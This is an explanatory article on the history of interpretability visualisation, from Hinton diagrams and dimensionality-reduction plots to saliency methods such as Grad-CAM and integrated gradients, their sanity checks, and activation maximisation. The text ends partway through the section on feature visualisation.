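# The history of visualisation in neural-network interpretability, from saliency maps to language-model tools

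## What is there to draw inside a neural network?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Its researchers rely heavily on pictures, including heatmaps over photographs, synthetic images, scatter plots, coloured text and wiring diagrams. Nearly all of these start from the same few kinds of number. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that anyone who has the network can read off every weight, activation and gradient in it, a kind of access that neuroscientists lack and would value highly. Working out what these values represent is harder.

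### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a long formula built from simple units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear rule. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the ones after it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, because the task does not specify what their units should compute.

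The textbook chapter *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) describes a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network has two computing units, one hidden and one at the output. The hidden unit adds the two inputs and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both are on. The output unit adds the same two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit's activation, with a weight of −2. It switches on if the total exceeds 0.5.

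| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The weights stay the same from row to row, while the activations change with the input.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity in the network changes when another changes slightly. On/off switches are useless for this, since a small change to an input usually has no effect. So let the hidden unit output the amount by which its sum exceeds 1, or zero if the sum is lower, and let the output unit pass on its total unchanged. The table keeps the same values, but small changes to the inputs now affect the output. With both inputs at 0, raising the first input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, so the gradient is +1. With both inputs at 1, the same change adds 0.01 directly and subtracts 0.02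 through the hidden unit, so the gradient is −1. The gradient differs even though only the input has changed, so a picture made from gradients holds for one input at a time.

Multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding the results is the chain rule of calculus. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used it to train networks in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their procedure starts from the error at the output, works backwards to find the gradient of that error with respect to every weight, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

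### Drawing the whole thing

Researchers drew small neural networks in full long before the image classifiers of the 2010s. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect mirror symmetry, and printed a diagram of it with the weights written on the connections. Readers can see from the diagram how the network solves the task. Weights at equal distances from the midpoint are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical input cancels to zero. The weights on each side are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other input can cancel.

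The same article describes a larger network that learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. It plots this network's weights as rectangles instead of drawing arrows, with white for positive weights, black for negative ones, and area showing the size of each weight. The plot showed that one hidden unit mostly separated the English people from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input, which had a separate unit for each person.

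These plots became known as Hinton diagrams. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, objected that Hinton diagrams lose the layout of the network, and proposed a "bond diagram" that draws each weight as a triangle pointing from one node to the next. Their animations ran in real time on an ordinary workstation for networks of up to about 30 weights, and they left networks with thousands of nodes for future work. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, note that a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus is often credited with popularising visualisation in machine learning, though the research had started well before then.

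### The activations of an image network as a cube

Drawing every weight no longer works for a network that classifies photographs. Such networks are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detectors at every position in the image. Each detector produces one channel, a grid of activations showing how strongly it responded at each position. The first layer's weights are still easy to draw as tiny colour images, because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The second layer's weights can't be drawn this way, because its inputs are dozens or hundreds of channels that don't correspond to colours.

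Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose neurons seemed to them unusually meaningful. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), they pictured a layer's activations for one photograph as a three-dimensional cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the channel. For example, a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels holds 98,000 activations per photograph, so any display of them has to divide the cube up somehow.

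Cutting the cube at one position gives 500 numbers, which cover everything the layer detected there. Over a dog's head, the detectors for ears, snouts and fur might all be strongly active, and a display that gives the position a single score cannot show which ones were. Cutting out one channel gives a 14 by 14 grid, which fits over the photograph as a heatmap and shows where, for example, the floppy-ear detector fired. If a display then sums the channel into a single figure for its effect on the answer, the location is lost. A single neuron is one cell of the cube, and its value is how strongly one detector fired at one position. Showing every neuron separately loses nothing, but there are 98,000 of them, too many for anyone to look through.

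Olah and colleagues also tried dividing the cube in ways that follow none of its axes. They flattened it into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find groups of positions and channels that were active together. This standard method approximates a table as the sum of a few simple patterns. A handful of such groups can summarise a layer, but they apply to only one photograph and have to be recomputed for the next. They acknowledge that any grouping gives up information to produce something a person can take in, and better graphics do not remove this trade-off.

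### The transformer

Most language models are transformers, whose activations have a different shape from an image network's. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that runs into the thousands in large models. Each layer then adds to this vector using two types of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the tokens it may draw on, and brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. Feed-forward layers, whose units are much like the hidden unit in the exclusive-or example, work on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The activations for one text at one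 layer therefore form a flat table of tokens by vector components. Only one axis of this table matches the input, by following the order of the words, whereas two axes of the image network's cube matched the photograph.

### Flattening many dimensions into two

The list of 500 numbers at one position of the cube is also a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and a token's vector is a point in a space of thousands. Dimensionality reduction methods map such points to two or three dimensions so that they can be plotted. Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* describes the typical use, which is to run every item of a dataset through a trained network, record the activations in one hidden layer, and plot each item as a dot. Researchers hope that dots close together represent items the network treats alike. Hohman and colleagues mention a translation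 system whose developers plotted its internal vectors for sentences in several languages to support the idea that the system had formed a representation common to all of them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the three common methods. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and plots the points on those two axes. Clusters that differ only in other directions overlap in the plot.

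The second method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), is designed to keep neighbours together rather than preserve overall distances. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes how it works. For each point, the algorithm gives every other point at distance d a score of exp(−d²/2σ²), then divides by the sum of these scores so that they add up to one and nearby points get most of the total. The width σ varies from point to point and depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm then averages each pair's scores in the two directions. It scores pairs of dots on the plot in a similar way, using the formula 1/(1 + d²), which falls off more slowly, and moves the dots until the two sets of scores match as closely as it can get them. It measures the mismatch with the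 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a newer relative that builds a graph of near neighbours, then lays it out by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, explains that both methods typically start from a PCA and involve some randomness, so each run gives a slightly different picture and the coordinates are arbitrary.

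Earlier theory showed that t-SNE will display clusters in the data if they are sufficiently well separated. But the plot can't be used to judge how well separated the clusters in the data are. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes and which has exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots.

This follows from the formula, because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies every score by the same factor, which the division cancels. Suppose one point has neighbours at distances 1 and 3, with squares of 1 and 9. Add 1,000 to both squares and the distances become about 31.6 and 31.8. The farther neighbour was three times as far away and is now less than half a percent farther, but the algorithm treats both cases identically. Adding the constant preserves the order of the neighbours but not the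 strength of the grouping. The three researchers built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells and got a nearly indistinguishable plot.

They also found that t-SNE can hide clusters. They took two high-dimensional clouds of points that t-SNE separated correctly and added a single point at their common centre, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. The method also fails to show extreme outliers, because it cannot place one dot very far from all the others.

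Part of the problem comes from drawing in two dimensions, and a better algorithm would not remove it. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represented data as a graph in which an edge joins each pair of neighbours, and asked how many dimensions a layout needs to keep neighbours close and everything else apart. For the vast majority of possible graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three are too few for a large dataset. A network's activations are not a random sample from all possible graphs, and the theorem does not measure how distorted any particular plot is. But they proved a similar bound for graphs with obvious clusters, where people are most confident in the plot.

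*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them, despite years of warnings. The same review cites evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are better than PCA for spotting clusters, so going back to PCA does not solve the problem in general. A scatter plot of activations is best used to suggest guesses, which can then be checked against the distances between the original activations.

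### Which parts mattered, and what does this unit respond to?

Most displays in the field answer one of two questions. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces both questions to the 2012 success of AlexNet, a deep network that beat its competitors at classifying photographs. Older interpretable models took meaningful inputs, such as age or heart rate, and used a simple calculation to produce the output. In a deep network like AlexNet, a single pixel means very little and the calculation is too long to follow, so researchers had to recover some meaning after training.

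The first question is which parts of a particular input mattered for its output. Attribution methods divide responsibility for the output among pixels, words or internal units, and a saliency map displays the result as a heatmap over the input. One simple attribution method multiplies a unit's activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, the hidden unit's share is 1 × −2 = −2, which cancels the two inputs' direct contributions of +1 each. With only one input on, the hidden unit's share is zero. Olah and colleagues used the same product in GoogLeNet, but stressed that the field had no settled method.

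The second question is what the unit responds to across all the inputs it might receive. The hidden unit above responds when both inputs are on, and this description holds for every row of the table. Researchers cannot read such a formula off a neuron in an image network, so they either collect dataset examples, which are the real images that activate it most, or use feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that makes the neuron fire strongly. Voss and colleagues compare these synthetic images to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering compiled code.

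An attribution to channel 312 is of little use to a reader who does not know what the channel detects. A feature visualisation may suggest that it detects floppy ears, but the reader still needs the attribution to find out whether the ears affected the network's answer for a particular photograph of a Labrador.

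## How does a saliency map work, and can it be trusted?

### Covering up parts of the photograph

The most direct way to find out which parts of a photograph affected a classifier's answer is to cover them one at a time and see whether the answer changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting each probability at the square's position produces a heatmap. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

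In two other photographs, the most active channel responded to a different part of the image from the one that most affected the classifier's answer. In one, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, the most active channel responded to faces, but the answer depended on a dog.

Occlusion is an experiment on the network and needs no access to its internal workings. But it is slow, since one map can take hundreds of runs, and Bau notes that choosing a grey square over a blur or a circle is arbitrary. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021) adds that covering one region at a time ignores how regions depend on each other. If either eye is enough for the network to recognise a dog, covering just one leaves the score unchanged, and neither eye appears on the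 heatmap.

Zeiler and Fergus also worked backwards from single activations, using a method called deconvolution. They ran a photograph through the network, kept one activation in a chosen layer, set the rest of that layer to zero, then reversed the layers below until they reached pixels. To reverse each convolution, they applied the same detectors flipped. Max-pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so they recorded where each largest value had been and put it back there. The remaining operation, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, like the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network. They applied the same rule to the signal on the way back.

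The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph with the parts that excited the unit emphasised. Deconvolution showed that one channel was responding to grass in the background, although the photographs that most excited it seemed to have little else in common. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve a network like AlexNet. Its second layer showed artefacts, which they traced to the large steps between neighbouring detector positions in the first layer. They made the detectors and the steps smaller, and the network classified photographs more accurately.

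### The gradient of the class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got a value for every pixel from a single backward pass. They started from a classifier whose score for a class is just a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is more complicated, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that sum are the gradient:

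w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and therefore three gradients. The saliency map M shows the largest of the three, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would alter the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues turned these maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object locations. Their network was trained only on image labels, so the gradient carries information about where objects are, but the contest did not test whether it shows what the network relied on.

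They also worked out that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as ordinary backpropagation. The steps through convolutions and max-pooling match, and only the treatment of the ReLU differs.

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network without max-pooling and found that deconvolution no longer produced sharp, recognisable images from its higher layers. They fixed this by combining the ReLU rules of backpropagation and deconvolution, a method they called guided backpropagation.

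| Method | When the backward signal passes through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The unit was active on the forward pass |
| Deconvolution | The backward signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both conditions hold |

The new images were much cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not compute a true gradient. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, the gradient for the first input is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at the hidden unit and keeps only the direct path, which gives +1. This has the wrong sign, because increasing the first input would lower the network's output.

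### Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrated another weakness of guided backpropagation with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so neither could explain why the network had chosen one answer over the other.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) had already introduced class activation maps, which do separate the classes. They require a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Because averaging and weighting can happen in either order, multiplying each channel's grid by its weight for "cat" and adding up the grids gives a heatmap whose average is the score for "cat", apart from any constant term. Most networks do not end with these steps,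 and changing them means retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that a modified version of the classifier VGG-16 got 33.4% of images wrong on its first guess, compared with 30.4% for the original.

Their own method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, leaves the network as it is and uses gradients in place of the missing weights. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), y the score for the chosen class, and Z the number of positions. The weight of channel k is the average gradient of the score over that channel:

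αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Setting negative totals to zero removes regions that count against the class. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. In VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which looks blurry when software enlarges it to cover the photograph. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a guided-backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

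Grad-CAM gives the same map as class activation mapping on networks that both methods can handle. On other networks, its channel weights are an approximation. A channel that raises the score in one corner of the image and lowers it in another can have an average gradient near zero and disappear from the map. Bau notes that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification, though it works well in practice.

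### Sensitivity and contribution

How sensitive the output is to an input is different from how much that input contributed to it. For example, if f = 3a + 0.5b with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the output is more sensitive to a (3 versus 0.5), but b contributes more to it (1 versus 0.3).

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.3 | 1 |

Input a ranks first by gradient, because a small change in a has six times the effect of the same change in b. Input b ranks first when each gradient is multiplied by its input, because b supplied 1 of the total of 1.3. Both rankings are correct, but heatmaps are rarely labelled with which of the two they show.

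Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that, if black is represented by 0, multiplying by the input always gives black pixels a score of 0. The map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly.

Both measures also fail when the output has levelled off. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen in a classifier when a photograph contains far more evidence for a class than is needed to identify it.

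Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along the way from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the actual input. For photographs the baseline is usually a black image. Integrated gradients, as they called the method, gives input i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the network's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the path goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This is exactly the difference between f(2) and f(0). The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice,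 the method replaces the integral with a sum of between 20 and 300 gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from conditions they thought any attribution should meet. One condition, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all fail this condition. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. This rules out DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which solve the levelling-off problem by replacing gradients with larger steps at each layer.

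Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy both conditions. The three researchers proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but averaging over several paths can do so too. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics averages over the two orders in which the inputs could be switched on, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several later proofs that use different sets of conditions to single out the straight line, but stresses that each proof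 covers only kinds of method and path that were fixed in advance.

The user must also choose a baseline. A black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no attribution. The Gradient describes a 2020 variant that avoids this choice by moving from a blurred copy of the photograph to the sharp one.

### Averaging over noisy copies

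Plain gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates too quickly to mean much at any single point. To check, they gradually altered a photograph by an amount too small to see and tracked the gradient for one pixel. The gradient varied widely, although the network classified every version correctly.

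Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map M, repeats this n times and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

*SmoothGrad* reports the clearest maps with noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and little improvement after averaging over 50 noisy copies of the image. The same averaging works with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. But the results were judged by eye, and the paper notes that the speckle could accurately reflect how the network works. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range a real image can have, and that these samples add noise of their own to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62%.

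Smilkov and colleagues also found that the choice of colours can change the impression a map gives. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, for example at the 99th percentile, the map can come out almost entirely black. Another choice is whether to show the gradient's sign. A positive gradient is evidence for the class on handwritten digits, which are always white, but on ordinary photographs the sign depends on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, and the maps were clearer without it.

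### Testing a map without knowing the right answer

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. Researchers cannot measure this directly because they have no correct map for a deep network to compare against. A map that highlights the object in a photograph may still be unfaithful, since the network might have relied on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on. Highlighting the leaf would be correct if the network used it.

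Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference. Over 2,510 photographs, they compared each method's map with how much the score changed when they masked each patch. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the patches in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation maps and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. The figures support that ranking, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak. Occlusion is also a doubtful reference because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a score may drop just because the network has never seen a photograph with a patch missing. They found no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

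In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. They presented this as robustness, but it also means that a heatmap covering the dog is no evidence that the network recognised one.

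### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change if the weights do. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights were left. At each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and also tried randomising a single layer while leaving the others intact.

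The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomised, as they should, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In the maps for one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map remained high if the researchers ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone comparing the maps by eye could miss this change because the picture looked much the same.

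In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that nothing in a picture predicted its label, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for them than for networks trained on the true labels. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, and the digit also remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The researchers compared this to an explanation of CT scans that stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random, and so cannot be about the connection between scan and diagnosis.

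According to Bau's summary of the paper, maps made from gradients look nearly the same after scrambling. That summary is too broad, because the plain gradient passed both tests.

### Why tracing edges looks like explaining

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that survived randomisation looked like the output of an edge detector, standard image software that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training, but it still outlines the bird in a photograph of one. Someone who expects the bird to matter can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

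"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how an untrained network can produce a saliency map with edges. Its example applies one small detector everywhere in a picture, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The effect appears even in a single row of pixels that is bright on the left and dark on the right. Suppose the detector at each pixel doubles that pixel's brightness, subtracts the brightness of the pixel to its left, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

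| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detector output | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the total | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pixel affects two detectors, its own with a weight of 2 and its right-hand neighbour's with a weight of −1. Where both are active, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, whether the area is bright or dark. At the edge, the detector at pixel 4 gets 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. This leaves pixel 3 with a gradient of 2 and pixel 4 with a gradient of −1. The gradient is therefore uniform except beside the edge, even though the weights were arbitrary and the network has no task. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but did not prove it.

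Multiplying by the input makes this worse. Even if the gradient is pure noise, its product with the photograph still contains the photograph's light and dark areas. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, which explains why the bird stayed visible. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions.

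### Shifting the input

A year earlier, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had tried the opposite kind of test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They changed something that makes no difference to the network and checked whether the map stayed the same. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for values from −1 to 0. The copy has the same weights, but each first-layer unit adds a constant that cancels the shift, so every activation, output and gradient is identical in the two networks.

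In the function f = 3a + 0.5b, shifting a by −1 changes its value from 0.1 to −0.9, and adding a constant of 3 to the function keeps the output at 1.3. The gradient for a is still 3, but gradient times input for a changes from 0.3 to −2.7, so a now seems to greatly lower the output, when before it seemed to raise it.

In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, meaning the lowest pixel value in the data, because this value shifted with the rest of the data. It failed with a baseline of zero. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was averaging. Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails Adebayo and colleagues' tests because its maps depend heavily on the shapes in the picture and very little on the pixel values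 or the network's weights.

Kindermans and colleagues then showed that someone could exploit the weakness. They chose a hand-drawn cat as the map they wanted for an image x of a digit, and calculated the shift m that would produce it. Gradient times input for the shifted image is (x + m) multiplied by the gradient, so m has to be the cat divided by the gradient, minus x. They limited the shift so that the digit stayed readable. The network classified the digit as before, but the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients, with either baseline, visibly showed a cat. They were more worried about sound and text, where a false explanation would be harder to spot than a cat in a heatmap over a digit.

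Integrated gradients gives exactly the original map under any shift if the baseline is shifted in the same way as the input, because the two shifts cancel in x − x′. The black baseline failed against the cat because the researchers built it from the lowest pixel value instead of shifting the original black image. The researchers acknowledge that normalising the data first to counter the shift would solve the problem for many of the methods. The experiment therefore shows that the map depends on a baseline and on preprocessing steps that a reader of the map usually knows nothing about, not that integrated gradients gets the arithmetic wrong.

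### A dispute about the sanity checks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, because there is little else to highlight. To avoid this, the researchers made images with two objects each, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and left a third with random weights.

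On these images, the maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from the random network's maps. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed, and the researchers concluded that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer one over the other.

This is a strong objection to using the test to rank methods. But it doesn't help someone who has only a guided-backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph. Adebayo and colleagues' original result still applies to that map, which would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. For the two-object images, the right answer is partly known, because only one of the objects predicts the label. But researchers have to build such images themselves, and the 2021 article acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct map is in general.

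Randomisation has nevertheless become a routine part of evaluating attribution methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists the tests among the standard evaluations and notes that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had done well on other measures despite being insensitive to the model.

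Passing the randomisation tests doesn't show that a saliency map can be trusted either. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to reject methods, not to certify them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier called HiT that produces its own saliency maps. Its developers randomised the layers one after another, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the model really relies on the highlighted regions. The test can't support that conclusion, because a map that used the network's weights to put random colours on the photograph would also change completely.

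### Heatmaps in use

Bau (2024) describes Grad-CAM as widely used and points to free software such as Captum, which implements most of the methods above, and Inseq, which applies them to language models. A map over pixels doesn't show what the network detected at each place, which was the main complaint about these maps in the journal Distill.

Selvaraju and colleagues' most persuasive example of a useful heatmap includes a follow-up experiment. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on similar pictures but reached only 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors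 and male nurses while keeping the total the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the imbalance without a heatmap, but only if someone had thought to do it.

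## How do researchers picture what a neuron responds to?

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a nurse's hairstyle, but not what any particular unit inside the network responds to. To see that, researchers use dataset examples or feature visualisations, which they usually make by a procedure called activation maximisation.

### Climbing the gradient

Training changes a network's weights to suit its images. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes an image to suit one unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the aim as

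x* = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation when the network processes image x. No formula produces the best image directly, so the software starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step it runs the image through the network, works backwards to find the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

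x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

The learning rate η sets how much each step changes the image. Gradient ascent usually ends near a local maximum, where no small change to the image would increase the unit's activation, although a very different image might activate it more. Simonyan and colleagues used a similar gradient for their saliency maps but did not change the photograph.

Most versions also subtract a penalty R(x) for images with some unwanted property, with a number λ that sets how heavily it counts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) writes the objective as

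x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

The choice of penalty can change the picture a great deal. Take a unit that receives just two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and outputs 3a + 0.5b. Without a penalty both pixels rise to 1, because raising either one raises the activation, and the picture is plain white. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing what image classifiers compute, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. Similar penalties have this effect on the two-pixel picture:

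| Penalty | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5(a² + b²) | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1.5(a² + b²) + 1.5(a − b)² | 0.72 | 0.44 |

All three pictures show the same unit. With only the penalty on large values, the pixels are in the ratio 6:1, the same as the unit's weights. Adding the penalty on differences brings the ratio below 2:1.

Researchers also have to decide what f should measure. In the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximised a whole channel, so that the pattern could appear anywhere in the image. To picture a class such as "Labrador", they maximised its raw score, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Maximising the probability instead produced worse images, possibly because a probability can also rise when the evidence for every other class falls. They were not sure of this explanation, since probabilities may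 simply be harder to optimise.

### Why the plain version gives noise

On a real network, activation maximisation without a penalty produces a speckled image that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* connects these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. One example is the photograph of a dog and a cat that the network classified as an "airliner" in the Grad-CAM experiments.

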